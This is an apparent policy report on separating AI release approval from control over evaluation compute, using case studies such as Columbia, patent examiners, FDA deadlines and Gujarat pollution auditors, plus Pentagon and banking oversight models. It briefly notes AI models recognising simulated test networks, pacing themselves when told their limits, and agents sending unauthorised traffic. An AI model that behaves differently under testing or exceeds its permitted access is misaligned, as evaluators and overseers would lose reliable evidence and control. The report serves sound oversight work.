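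One organisation, NASA's Space Shuttle Program, was responsible for the shuttle's schedule, cost, safety and technical requirements. It also controlled waivers, which let a shuttle fly without meeting a requirement. The programme bought safety services from the safety offices at NASA's field centres, so its budget limited how much checking they did. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that the safety experts depended for their livelihoods on the programmes they oversaw.

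A separate safety office at NASA headquarters also had to sign the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly, so formally the programme could not approve a launch alone. But the safety organisation relied on the programme for resources and could not carry out detailed analyses of its own. In the board's account, safety staff could either approve the programme's engineering work without checking it or argue against it in meetings where the programme almost always had more information. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters. He ran the pre-launch safety review for headquarters while advising the shuttle's managers on safety, so he was assessing his own work.

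The closest parallel to a refusal of evaluation compute came while Columbia was in orbit. Engineers assessing the foam strike asked for images of the shuttle that might have revealed the damage, but the programme's managers refused. The engineers then had to prove without those images that the shuttle was in danger, and the accident investigation board wrote that NASA had inverted the burden of proof. They had to rely on a prediction tool called Crater, although the foam was 400 times larger than the objects it was designed to model.

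The board found overwhelming evidence that the managers had decided the foam strike was a maintenance problem long before any analysis began, so they do not seem to have feared what the images would show. They were also under pressure to keep the construction of the International Space Station on schedule. Motivated reasoning could explain the refusal, but so could overconfidence after 22 years of foam strikes that had never destroyed a shuttle.

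### Moving the office but not the money

NASA had already tried to separate safety from the programme. After the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office that would report to the head of NASA and have direct authority across the agency, with enough staff to use it. NASA created a headquarters office that July, but its head did not get direct authority, and safety work still depended on other programmes and centres for funding. In 1990, GAO found that the field centres' safety offices got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. GAO called for central funding, which NASA had still not introduced when Columbia flew its last mission.

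The Columbia board recommended that NASA separate both technical authority and its funding from the shuttle programme. An independent technical authority would set the shuttle's technical standards, decide on all waivers and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the programme's safety staff. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as quoted by the journalist Graham Warwick.

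NASA set up an independent technical authority under its chief engineer before the shuttle flew again in July 2005. The remaining 22 flights, which ended in 2011, all came home safely, but that is weak evidence that the change worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate it would complete 22 flights without a loss about two times in three. The board had also recommended preventing foam loss and improving imagery, as Spaceflight Now noted, so a better safety record could have had several causes.

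The board cited organisations that already separated these powers as evidence that separation could work. In the US Navy's submarine safety and nuclear propulsion programmes, programme managers do not hold technical or funding authority over safety. The Navy had run its nuclear ships for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research centre, checks Air Force rockets before launch using its own engineers and laboratories, free of schedule and cost pressure. The board gave a failure rate of 2.9% for launches with this kind of checking and 14.6% for commercial launches.

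That is a large gap, but the two groups may have flown different rockets on different budgets. The board also chose these organisations because they had good records, so it would not have picked one that separated the powers and had accidents anyway.

Columbia was one accident with many causes. Warwick noted that the shuttle's budget and workforce shrank by 40% in the 1990s. The board also criticised clumsy databases, the transfer of safety work to contractors and the habit of treating past success as proof of safety. A safety office with its own money might have ordered the images, but it might also have shared the managers' view of foam.

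### Patent examiners who lose time when they are promoted

Patent offices set how much time examiners get to approve or reject an application. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, tested whether examiners approve more applications when they get less time. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office spend an average of 19 hours on an application. Each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts an examiner's allotment by 10% to 15%, so those at the top grade get about half as long as those at the bottom.

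A shortage of time favours the patent applicant. Frakes and Wasserman explain that an examiner must presume an application meets the legal requirements, and to reject it must find and explain a reason, such as an earlier invention that already does the same thing. An examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason may have to grant the patent.

Frakes and Wasserman studied 1.4 million patent applications. Examiners at grade GS-14 of the federal pay scale had a grant rate 29% higher than those at GS-7, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling examination time would lower the patent office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points.

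Senior examiners differ from junior ones in more than their hours, so the difference between grades could have had other causes. Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat had already found that more experienced examiners grant more patents. The patent law blog Written Description (2014) noted that they had some evidence this was not just because of who stays in the job.

To isolate the effect of time, Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through a series of promotions. They found that examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them after promotions. Comparing examiners with their earlier selves removes any lasting difference between strict and lenient people. Experience builds up gradually, while the time allotment drops at promotion, so a change in behaviour at that point is more likely to come from lost time than from experience. Lost time is the most likely explanation,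 but a promotion also brings higher pay and perhaps more confidence, which could affect behaviour too.

Frakes and Wasserman conclude that the lost time leads examiners to grant invalid patents, but this assumes that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. If examiners with more time also rejected some good applications, some of the extra grants would be valid patents, and part of the 19-point drop would be a loss to inventors.

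The patent office has something like a dual role with a stake, because it sets the examiners' hours, decides the applications and has a financial incentive to grant patents when fee income runs short. In a later policy proposal, Frakes and Wasserman recommended changing the fees to weaken that incentive, giving examiners more time and limiting repeat applications. But the promotions they studied changed only the examiners' circumstances, not the office's finances, so the results measure the effect of having less time to review, whatever the reason for the shortage.

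### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs. Since 1992, it has collected fees from those companies and aimed to decide by target dates. In 1997, Congress shortened the standard deadline to 10 months and kept a 6-month deadline for priority drugs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). Critics argued that the fees created a conflict of interest by making the FDA too dependent on drug companies.

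The FDA promised to decide on 90% of new drugs by the deadline, although no law required it to. Its average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To*.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) studied what happened to drugs after approval, using data on the new molecular entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. Daniel Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that many approvals came just before the review deadline. Drugs approved in the last two months before it had four to five times the rate of later withdrawals or serious safety warnings, according to Relias Media's *News Briefs*. These drugs included the painkiller Vioxx, which left the market in 2004 because it increased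 the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

The comparison group included both drugs that the FDA approved faster and drugs that missed the deadline, which helps to rule out two simple explanations. If speed were the problem, the fastest approvals should have been the riskiest. If the reason were that difficult drugs take longer to review, the drugs that missed the deadline should have done even worse. The pattern fits a reviewer who still has doubts near the deadline and approves the drug instead of asking for more time.

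This comparison doesn't prove that the deadline caused the harm, because nobody assigned drugs to approval dates at random. Reviewers might have let the deadline pass for the drugs that worried them most and then resolved those worries, which would make the drugs approved after the deadline look unusually safe.

The size of the effect is also in dispute. The FDA prepared a rebuttal soon after the paper was published, according to *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* in the trade publication Pink Sheet. The paper was later corrected. The four- to five-fold figure is therefore an early estimate and a poor basis for calculating the risk of a rushed AI release. Few drugs are withdrawn, so reclassifying even a handful of cases could change the ratio noticeably.

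According to Psychiatric Times, Carpenter and his co-authors argued that hiring more reviewers and relying less on deadlines would keep reviews just as efficient without the added risk. This is a plausible reading of their results, but they did not test it. They also counted safety problems but not the benefit to patients who got a good drug sooner, which any decision about deadlines has to include.

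### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on who should choose and pay a checker comes from a randomised trial that ran for two years with Gujarat's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). A 1996 court order required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

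The old system had two safeguards. An auditor could work for the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and could lose its licence for a false report. However, factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new arrangement with four parts:

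- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Independent engineers, without warning, measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Engineers also checked a sample of factories in the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual emissions. Auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59% over it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

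Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement reduced this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. The change seems to have come from more honest reporting rather than better auditors, because some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied.

Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, mostly because they discharged less into the water. The dirtiest factories made almost all of the reductions. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

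The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was slightly above the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Factories slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report.

The average reduction in pollution is less certain than the change in reporting. It depends partly on extremely high readings from a few factories in the old system. When those readings are capped, the reduction falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues thought the extreme readings were genuine, since the same factories had polluted heavily before. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought $7,300 in benefits, mostly from cleaner air and water, but warned that these figures relied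 on strong assumptions.

The researchers also could not tell which part of the package produced the results. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but they had not randomised its timing. Some parts might not work alone. Auditors could accept higher pay and still please the factory if nobody checked their readings, and checks would do less if the factory could still replace a strict auditor. Two years may also have been too short for auditors and engineers to start colluding.

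### What each body of evidence isolates

| Evidence | What differed | What it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia | Nothing by design; one organisation held schedule, budget and safety | A dual role can leave safety staff without the means to challenge a decision | One accident with many causes |
| Patent examiners | Hours per application, which fell at promotion | Less review time leads to more approvals | Promotions change more than time, and extra grants may be valid |
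| Drug deadlines | How close approval came to the target date | Deadline approvals may carry more risk | No random assignment, and a disputed, corrected estimate |
| Gujarat auditors | Assignment, pay, checks and bonuses together | Checkers report more honestly when the firm they check does not pick or pay them, and others check their work | Four changes in one package |

The patent and drug studies found effects even though nobody in charge of the reviewers' time favoured a particular applicant, so a shortage of time was apparently enough to cause them. This weakens one argument for separating the powers at an AI developer, because an independent allocator with too few processors could cause the same errors as an executive who wants a launch.

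The Gujarat trial changed auditors' incentives and found a large effect on their reports, but it also raised their fees to cover the real cost of the work. So part of the improvement may have come from auditors being able to afford the measurements. This suggests that an AI developer that changes who controls its testers without giving them enough compute might achieve much less than the trial did.

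### Which lessons carry over to AI testing

The patent result applies best where a developer releases a model unless testers find a problem. An examiner who runs out of time usually has to grant the patent, and a testing team that runs out of compute will usually report that it found no problem. The effect should be weaker where a developer treats a model as dangerous until tests rule that out, as OpenAI has sometimes done. The 19-point estimate does not apply in either case, because it depends on how patent examiners search and how often applications should be rejected.

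The drug study gives reason to worry about launch dates. An AI developer usually sets its own date and can move it, whereas the FDA's reviewers worked to targets that the agency had agreed with others. That should make delay easier for the developer, but its approvers may also have more to gain from being on time. In principle, researchers could look for approvals that cluster just before promised launches and compare how those models and other models behave afterwards. But they would need many releases and a reliable record of harm, and there are far fewer major AI models than drugs.

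The Gujarat finding most relevant to AI is that the same audit firms reported differently under different terms. Outside testers who depend on a developer for access face a pressure similar to that on auditors in the old system, and Lawrence Chan's remark about staying on a company's "good side" would fit those auditors too. Staff testers are even more dependent, since the developer pays their salaries and they cannot easily switch to another client.

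The engineers in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again and expect a similar result, but a second AI testing team might get a different result because it used a better scaffold or a larger token limit. That difference would not show that the original team had been dishonest. Rechecking would work best for questions with definite answers, such as how many attempts the testers made or whether a recorded break-in succeeded, and would be less conclusive about the most a model can do.

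Gujarat's auditors also gave false readings, whereas the team in the invented case reported truthfully, so a bonus for accuracy would not have helped it. The closest match is the underpriced audit, where the fee was too low to cover collecting the evidence. The auditors made up the missing numbers, which an honest AI tester would leave blank.

Columbia is the closest structural match to the dual role. Its most useful lesson is that a safety office's own name, seat at the meeting and even signature on the launch certificate did little while the programme still paid for the analysis. A head of safety at an AI developer who can refuse to approve a release but must ask the launch's sponsor for processors would be in much the same position. NASA's managers turned down the images even though their own colleagues' lives were at risk, so concern about the outcome does not guarantee that an approver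 will look for bad news. The comparison is limited, however, because a shuttle carries a known crew on a single flight, while a released model may have millions of users and its harms may take months to appear.

The Gujarat factories suggest that honest testing is not enough on its own. Those slightly over the legal limit barely changed, apparently because they did not expect the regulator to punish them. Likewise, if the hypothetical executive had granted all hundred attempts and the model had broken in twice, the result would have protected nobody unless someone was prepared to hold back the release because of it.

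## How can approval and allocation be separated?

A developer can separate approval from allocation without creating a new department. It can reserve compute for testing, give the testing budget to someone outside the release chain, require a certificate that the tests were adequate, fix the test plan in advance, let testers appeal against a refusal, or have a conflicted approver step aside. These six arrangements guard against different distortions, so most developers would need more than one. Some of them have working models in US defence and banking.

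### A guaranteed minimum of compute

A developer could promise its testers a minimum amount of compute before anyone knows how a particular model will perform. If the company in the hypothetical case had reserved 500 processors for testing all year, the executive could not have taken them for the launch, and the team could have started work without asking. This protects against compute arriving late and against testers giving up on requests they expect to be refused. However, someone could still steer the compute towards tests the model will probably pass.

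The minimum may also be too low. With 500 processors instead of 2,000, the team could have run only about a quarter of the extra attempts in two weeks. A model that breaks in on one of every fifty attempts would still have had about an even chance of failing every time.

A promise of minimum compute for evaluation has to be easy to check. OpenAI's own researchers were unsure how the company would count the 20% of its computing power that it pledged to Superalignment. The promise should state the number of processors, when testers can use them, and whether safety monitoring draws on the same processors. It should also cover engineers' time and early access to the final model, because testers may be unable to use the processors without them.

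If the company tests four models a year for two weeks each, processors reserved solely for release testing would be idle for about 85% of the year. The company could avoid most of this waste by lending them to training jobs that can save their progress and stop at short notice. The testers would need the power to take the processors back without asking the head of research, who might otherwise delay their return.

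An allocator may also treat the minimum as a maximum and refuse every request for more on the grounds that the testers already have their share. This problem gets worse over time, because newer models have generally gained more from large compute budgets. The company could instead set the minimum at enough compute to run each required test at a stated length and number of attempts, and revise it after every release. An allocator who refused a request above the minimum would have to give written reasons.

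### A budget holder outside the release chain

The company could also move the testing budget from the approver to someone who does not report to the approver and gains nothing from the launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended something similar for the shuttle's technical authority. An approver without the budget cannot grant compute in instalments, end a test at a convenient moment, or punish a stubborn tester by cutting next quarter's allocation.

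The main drawback of separating the powers is lost expertise, which is one of the best reasons for keeping them together. A budget holder from the finance department may not know that ten attempts on a harder network would teach the company more than a hundred on the old one. The company could limit this loss by letting the budget holder set only the total and leaving the testers to divide it. It could also let the approver add tests but not remove any, so that an approver who knew an important question was still open could pay to answer it but could not save money by leaving it open.

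The US Department of Defense's Test Resource Management Center does part of this job. Under the U.S. Code's *Department of Defense Test Resource Management Center* section, the Army, Navy and Air Force departments must send their proposed test budgets to the Center before the Defense Department's comptroller sees them. The Center's director then certifies whether the budgets are adequate. A military department also cannot close or substantially change a test facility until the director has approved its business case for doing so.

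The director can therefore block the closure of a test range but cannot block an inadequate budget. A finding of inadequacy goes to the Secretary of Defense, who had to report it to Congress until 31 December 2021. PolicyRisk's *Department of Defense Test Resource Management Center*, a copy of the law updated in September 2026, still lists that duty as terminated. The director reports to an Under Secretary who is outside the military departments but works for the same Secretary of Defense.

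The separation is weaker still for individual tests. According to the National Academies, the resources for a test often have to come from the budget of the weapon's own programme manager. An AI developer would have the same weakness if an independent office checked the company's total testing budget but each launch team paid for its own model's tests.

### A certificate of adequate testing

A company could require someone other than the approver to certify, before release, that the testing was adequate. The certifier would confirm how many runs the team planned and how many it made, list any tests it dropped, and judge whether the rest were enough to support a decision. They would not decide whether the model is safe. Certification would prevent the board from reading "nothing found" and assuming there were sixty runs when there were ten.

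The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has a similar role for weapons. Operational tests are field trials under realistic combat conditions. The U.S. Congress has barred major weapons from entering these tests until the Director approves the test plans in writing, including the projected funding. The Pentagon must also complete the tests before it moves a weapon beyond low-rate production. The Director judges the budget before there are any results to protect. An AI developer that required only a final signature would lose this advantage, because a manager could cut a test while the team was still planning it.

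The Director has a strong legal position but only partial control over resources. According to PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the President appoints the Director with the Senate's consent and must give Congress the reasons for any dismissal. The Director is independent of the officials who buy weapons, can see any departmental records needed for the job, and can take concerns to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval. The Director must report every year on waivers and departures from test plans. The Director decides how many units of a major weapon the department buys for testing, but the weapon's own programme pays for the tests, according to PolicyRisk.

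A certificate takes a senior person's time, and it gives the approver someone to blame if the model turns out to be dangerous. It is worth little if the signer depends on the approver for information or promotion. US bank supervisors have tried to define what makes such a checker effective. Banks use statistical models to predict, for example, which borrowers will default, and errors in them can cause large losses. In 2011, the Federal Reserve asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", or critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them corrected. It said this depends on "a combination of incentives, competence, and influence".

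The signer's incentives, competence and influence all matter for a certificate. A signer with a launch bonus has the wrong incentives, an accountant who cannot interpret a hacking test lacks competence, and a junior tester whom executives can ignore lacks influence.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the principle of effective challenge, which calls for expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. But it also states that the quality of a review depends on its rigour, not on the bank's organisational structure. A new organisation chart may therefore not solve the problem by itself, though a company could also use this point as an excuse not to separate the roles. The guidance recognises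 that model developers and reviewers may have conflicting incentives, and it expects a bank's procedures to specify the resources for monitoring and control.

Banks do not have to follow this guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to comply. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, though the regulators plan to ask for comments on banks' use of both.

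### A plan and stopping rule fixed in advance

Before seeing any results, testers can write down the number of attempts, the token limit, the tools and the stopping rule, and give a copy to someone outside the release chain. This prevents an approver from ending the test just because the early results look good.

The rule can also be deliberately lopsided. In the earlier example, a policy treats a model as dangerous if at least 25% of its hacking attempts succeed. The table compares three rules for a test of up to 40 attempts, using one model with a true success rate above 25% and one with a rate below it.

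| Stopping rule | Chance that a model with a 30% success rate passes | Chance that a model with a 20% success rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| Always make 40 attempts | 20% | 73% |
| Stop after 20 if the model is below the limit | 31% | 80% |
| Stop after 20 if the model is at or above the limit | 13% | 56% |

The last rule lets a team stop early for bad results but not for good ones, and it catches the most dangerous models. It also wrongly fails 44% of models with a 20% success rate, compared with 27% under the fixed plan. A developer might accept that for a severe danger, especially if a failure led to further testing rather than cancellation.

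A fixed plan can waste compute when testers learn something unexpected. If they find after five attempts that the model recognises the network is simulated, the other 95 planned attempts may be pointless. The team should be able to change the plan, provided it records the reason and someone outside the launch agrees to any reduction. A plan that is too small from the start is a more serious problem. An executive who can persuade the team to plan only ten attempts doesn't need to stop the test early, so a fixed plan works best when someone independent has approved its size.

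### An appeal that suspends the release date

In the invented case, the executive lost nothing by refusing the request. The company could change this by letting testers appeal a refusal to a reviewer outside the release chain and suspending the release date until the reviewer decides. An executive who refused compute to protect the release date would then risk delaying the release.

A request that nobody answers should count as refused after a day or two. Otherwise, an allocator could stall without formally refusing. Testers may also be afraid to appeal against someone who influences their careers. The company could avoid this by automatically sending every refusal to the reviewer.

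The main drawback of appeals is delay, and testers could use them to hold up a launch they dislike for other reasons. OpenAI's framework addresses a similar worry by not letting its Safety Advisory Group "filibuster". A company could instead give the reviewer five days to decide, allow one appeal per test, and accept appeals only about dangers that its safety policy covers.

Sometimes a delay would itself do harm, for instance if people needed the model to repair a security flaw that criminals were already exploiting. In urgent cases, the new banking guidance allows a bank to use a model before checking is complete if it pays more attention to the model's limitations and adds controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. An AI developer could similarly give the model to a few vetted customers while the appeal continued. The exception would need to be narrow, because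 executives who have promised a launch date will tend to consider their launch urgent.

### One refused request, step by step

Suppose the company in the invented case had an outside budget holder with a pool of 500 processors, a right of appeal and a required certificate. The executive would still control the company's other processors and would still want to launch on 1 March.

| Date | What happens |
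|---|---|
| 15 February | The team asks the budget holder for 2,000 processors for two weeks. The budget holder grants all 500 in the pool and asks the executive for the other 1,500. |
| 16 February | The executive refuses in writing, because the company will need the processors on launch day. |
| 17 February | The refusal goes to the reviewer, and the company suspends the release date. |
| 20 February | The reviewer finds that most of the launch processors are idle until the end of the month, and orders the executive to lend 1,500 until the tests are done. |
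| 5 March | The team completes its hundred attempts. |
| 6 March | The signer compares the attempts with the plan and certifies that the testing was adequate. |
| 7 March | The executive reads the results and decides whether to release the model. |

The launch slips by six days. The executive still makes the final decision, but on the basis of a hundred attempts instead of ten.

The reviewer might have rejected the appeal, perhaps because customers were already using the 1,500 processors. The team would then have had only the pool, and would have made fewer than forty attempts by the end of February. The signer could have refused to certify the tests, or certified them with a statement that the team had wanted a hundred attempts. To launch on 1 March, the executive would then have had to overrule the signer or accept the certificate with that statement. The company could require the board's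 consent for either choice.

The process could still fail if the signer and the reviewer both owed their jobs to the executive. It also would not address the problem of a model recognising that the test network is simulated, since nobody listed in the table checks whether the test was good.

### Recusal at small companies

At a company with thirty employees, the founder may approve releases, allocate the compute and own a third of the shares. The company may have nobody to spare as a budget holder, reviewer or signer, but the founder could still hand one of the two decisions to a deputy. Handing over allocation is probably easier, because the founder would remain fully responsible for the release. The deputy would decide how much testing the model needed, and the founder would have to wait for the results.

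Having a deputy allocate the compute costs little and removes the founder's direct control over the evidence, but the company loses the founder's knowledge of which tests matter. It fails if the deputy also owns shares or expects trouble for delaying the launch, and both are likely at a start-up. An outside director would be a better choice. The company could also pay an outside evaluator and buy it a block of cloud computing that nobody else can use. Based on AISI's costs, a set of hacking tests could cost tens of thousands of dollars, which many small developers could afford.

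Small banks face the same shortage of people. The 2026 guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and lets simpler banks use simpler checks. *Validating Models Under SR 26-2*, by the consultancy Ankura, suggests that banks with few staff may need outside reviewers or a clearer separation of duties. Ankura may have a commercial interest in recommending outside help, but a bank with two modellers has few other ways to get an independent opinion.

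### Apollo Research's two bodies

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), from the testing organisation Apollo Research, proposes a division of powers over internal deployment, when a company lets its own staff or systems use a new model. It recommends that each AI developer set up an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board.

The team, made up of technical and governance staff, would test the model, apply restrictions and report to the board. The board could ask for more tests or consult outside experts, and would then decide who in the company, if anyone, may use the model and for what purpose. The team would make the model available only after the board agreed. Stix and colleagues suggest filling the board with independent experts, who would have less of a conflict of interest than employees. For models that raise national security concerns,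 government officials could serve instead.

This proposal separates testing from approval, not approval from allocation. Stix and colleagues want the experts who carry out the tests to have adequate time, but when describing the two bodies they do not say who would fund the tests or supply the processors. If the testing team had to get its compute from a head of research who was eager to use the new model, the board could ask for a hundred attempts and receive ten.

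The board could control the testing budget itself. It would then both approve releases and allocate compute, but if its members had no stake in the model, they would have no conflict under the Institute of Medicine's definition, just as the scientist with the reserved pool of processors has none. Alternatively, the company could guarantee the team a minimum and let the board order more. Either addition would fit the proposal easily.

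Stix and colleagues acknowledge that an outside board is fallible, because others may be able to overrule or disband it. They cite what happened to OpenAI's previous board after it dismissed Sam Altman.

### A chief executive above both sides

All six arrangements share a weakness, since a chief executive can usually replace the budget holder, shrink the reserved pool or abolish the appeal. The Pentagon's test office had far more legal protection than any of them would have, and the Secretary of Defense still cut most of its staff.

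In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He argued that some of the office's work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons. Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* thought the cuts could get weapons into service faster but risked losing independent oversight.

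GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 weapons programmes on its list. Staff had to take on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and had trouble getting test data for about two months after a support contract stopped. Staff told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. Their office had lost most of its posts when they made this prediction, and GAO did not report that it had already come true.

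The Test Resource Management Center could not have certified the test office's reduced budget as inadequate, because its reviews do not cover that office's own spending. A developer that sets up an independent signer or reviewer should therefore decide who protects that person's budget.

Congress responded in 2025 by requiring the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. In August 2026, members of Congress who opposed the cuts wrote to Hegseth that the department was not meeting this requirement. Their letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), cites GAO figures showing that authorised civilian posts had fallen from 126 to 30. The dispute is hard to settle from the law alone because Congress did not specify how much money is enough. Anthropic's promise of "sufficient resources" also leaves the amount undefined.

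A company can make it harder for its chief executive to weaken these arrangements by requiring the board to approve, with written reasons, any cut to the guaranteed minimum and any dismissal of the budget holder. The board would need some independence from the business, which is doubtful where most directors also sit on the board of the company selling the model. The company could also delay such changes until after the next release, so a chief executive who wanted less testing of a particular model would have to ask before its testing began and before anyone could know the results.

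## What should developers disclose about evaluation resources, and does disclosure work?

A chief executive who has the power to abolish a pool of processors reserved for testing can do so quietly unless the company has to disclose how much compute its testers requested and received. With disclosure, the same people can still approve releases and allocate compute, but a board, a regulator or the public can see how much testing was done before a release. Disclosure takes little extra work because testers already need most of the figures to run their tests.

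### What a useful disclosure contains

The table lists seven things worth disclosing about each major test. The entries describe the hacking test in the invented case, with a few more invented details.

| What to disclose | Invented entry | What a reader can judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits per attempt | 20 million tokens or 12 hours | Whether the model ran out of room before it could finish |
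| Number of attempts | 100 planned, 10 made, none discarded | How easily the test could miss a rare success |
| Elicitation effort | One scaffold, three days of an engineer's time, safeguards removed | How hard the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability |
| Score against budget | No break-ins; on average 6 of 20 steps after 5 million tokens and 11 after 20 million | Whether a larger budget would probably have raised the score |
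| Tests planned but not run | 90 attempts | What the team thought it needed and did without |
| Compute requested and granted | 2,000 processors for two weeks requested, none granted | Whether the testers or the allocator limited the test |
| Who decided, and why | The executive who also approves the release; processors needed for launch day | Whether the allocator had a stake |

The score against budget most changes how readers will interpret the result. The team originally reported that the model never got in. This entry adds that the model got nearly twice as far with four times the tokens and was still progressing when it hit the limit, which is much less reassuring. Producing the entry also takes almost no extra work or compute, since the testers can record the model's progress at several points within the same attempt. They should check that a model given a low limit behaves as it does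 early in a long attempt, because a model that is told its limit may pace itself differently.

The figure for compute requested and granted is the easiest to game. Testers who expect a refusal stop asking, and the company can then report that it granted every request. Testers who know the company will publish the figure could ask for twice what they need. The best protection is to disclose the test plan the testers wrote before they knew how much compute was available, along with the reason for each later change.

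A board can use these figures to delay a launch only if it gets them before the decision. Publishing them later can still embarrass the executive and improve the next round of testing.

### What already gets published

Some of this is ordinary practice. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported about models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the elicitation standard in the European Union's code of practice. It records flexible token limits in hacking tests and results over five attempts in some weapons-related tests, among other practices. Those details belong in the first two rows of the table. Developers have released several newer models since the comparison was made in November 2025, so it is a poor guide to current system cards, the reports that developers publish with their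 models.

Organisations with no model to sell have disclosed more. Epoch AI published the limits and number of attempts for its Erdős test, and AISI has published scores at several token limits. These disclosures show that the technical rows are practical to fill in, at least for an organisation with no launch at stake.

Most of what the public knows about refused compute at OpenAI comes from Kahn's anonymous sources. The company could have settled much of the dispute over those refusals by publishing figures for just one of the rows on requests, refusals and decision-makers.

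### A record of each decision

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a developer write a record before acting on any important decision. The record would identify who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse it. The developer would add the outcome later. An independent supervisor would read the full record. The public would get a summary that names the person responsible for the decision but not the challengers, so that a junior employee could object safely.

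The proposal suits evaluation compute because it also covers decisions made before the release. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a release the last of potentially hundreds of decisions and want records of earlier ones, including which evaluations the developer ran. In the invented case, the refusal of 2,000 processors would have its own entry, with the testers' objection attached. If the model later helped someone break into a bank, a reviewer would check whether the executive had answered that objection in writing, and would not blame the executive just because the outcome was bad.

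Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a record only makes someone answerable. If nothing can follow from it, they write, "the name is decoration". A record also helps little if the company logs an objection after the decision, when it is too late to change it.

A narrower idea comes from administrative law, the rules that apply to government agencies. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, considers letting an AI system allocate a company's limited red-teaming resources, the people and compute it uses to attack its own models in search of weaknesses. He suggests requiring an explanation for each allocation and a human signature on very large changes.

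He had AI allocators in mind, but the requirement would work at least as well for an executive. Courts often lack the expertise to judge whether an agency decided correctly, so they check whether it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than a justification invented afterwards. A board that can't interpret a hacking test could review a refusal the same way, by asking what reason the executive gave on the day and whether the launch really needed those processors during those two weeks.

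### Two clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want developers to publish two numbers for each new model generation. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a predefined review.

They do not claim that checking must be faster than building, or that any particular ratio between the two is safe. The clocks are meant to warn of what they call review debt, which builds up when a developer trains or releases a new model before resolving the important uncertainties left by the last one. Each developer would publish a rule for what it must finish before the next major step. As an example of a delay worth measuring, they cite OpenAI, whose engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit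 in July.

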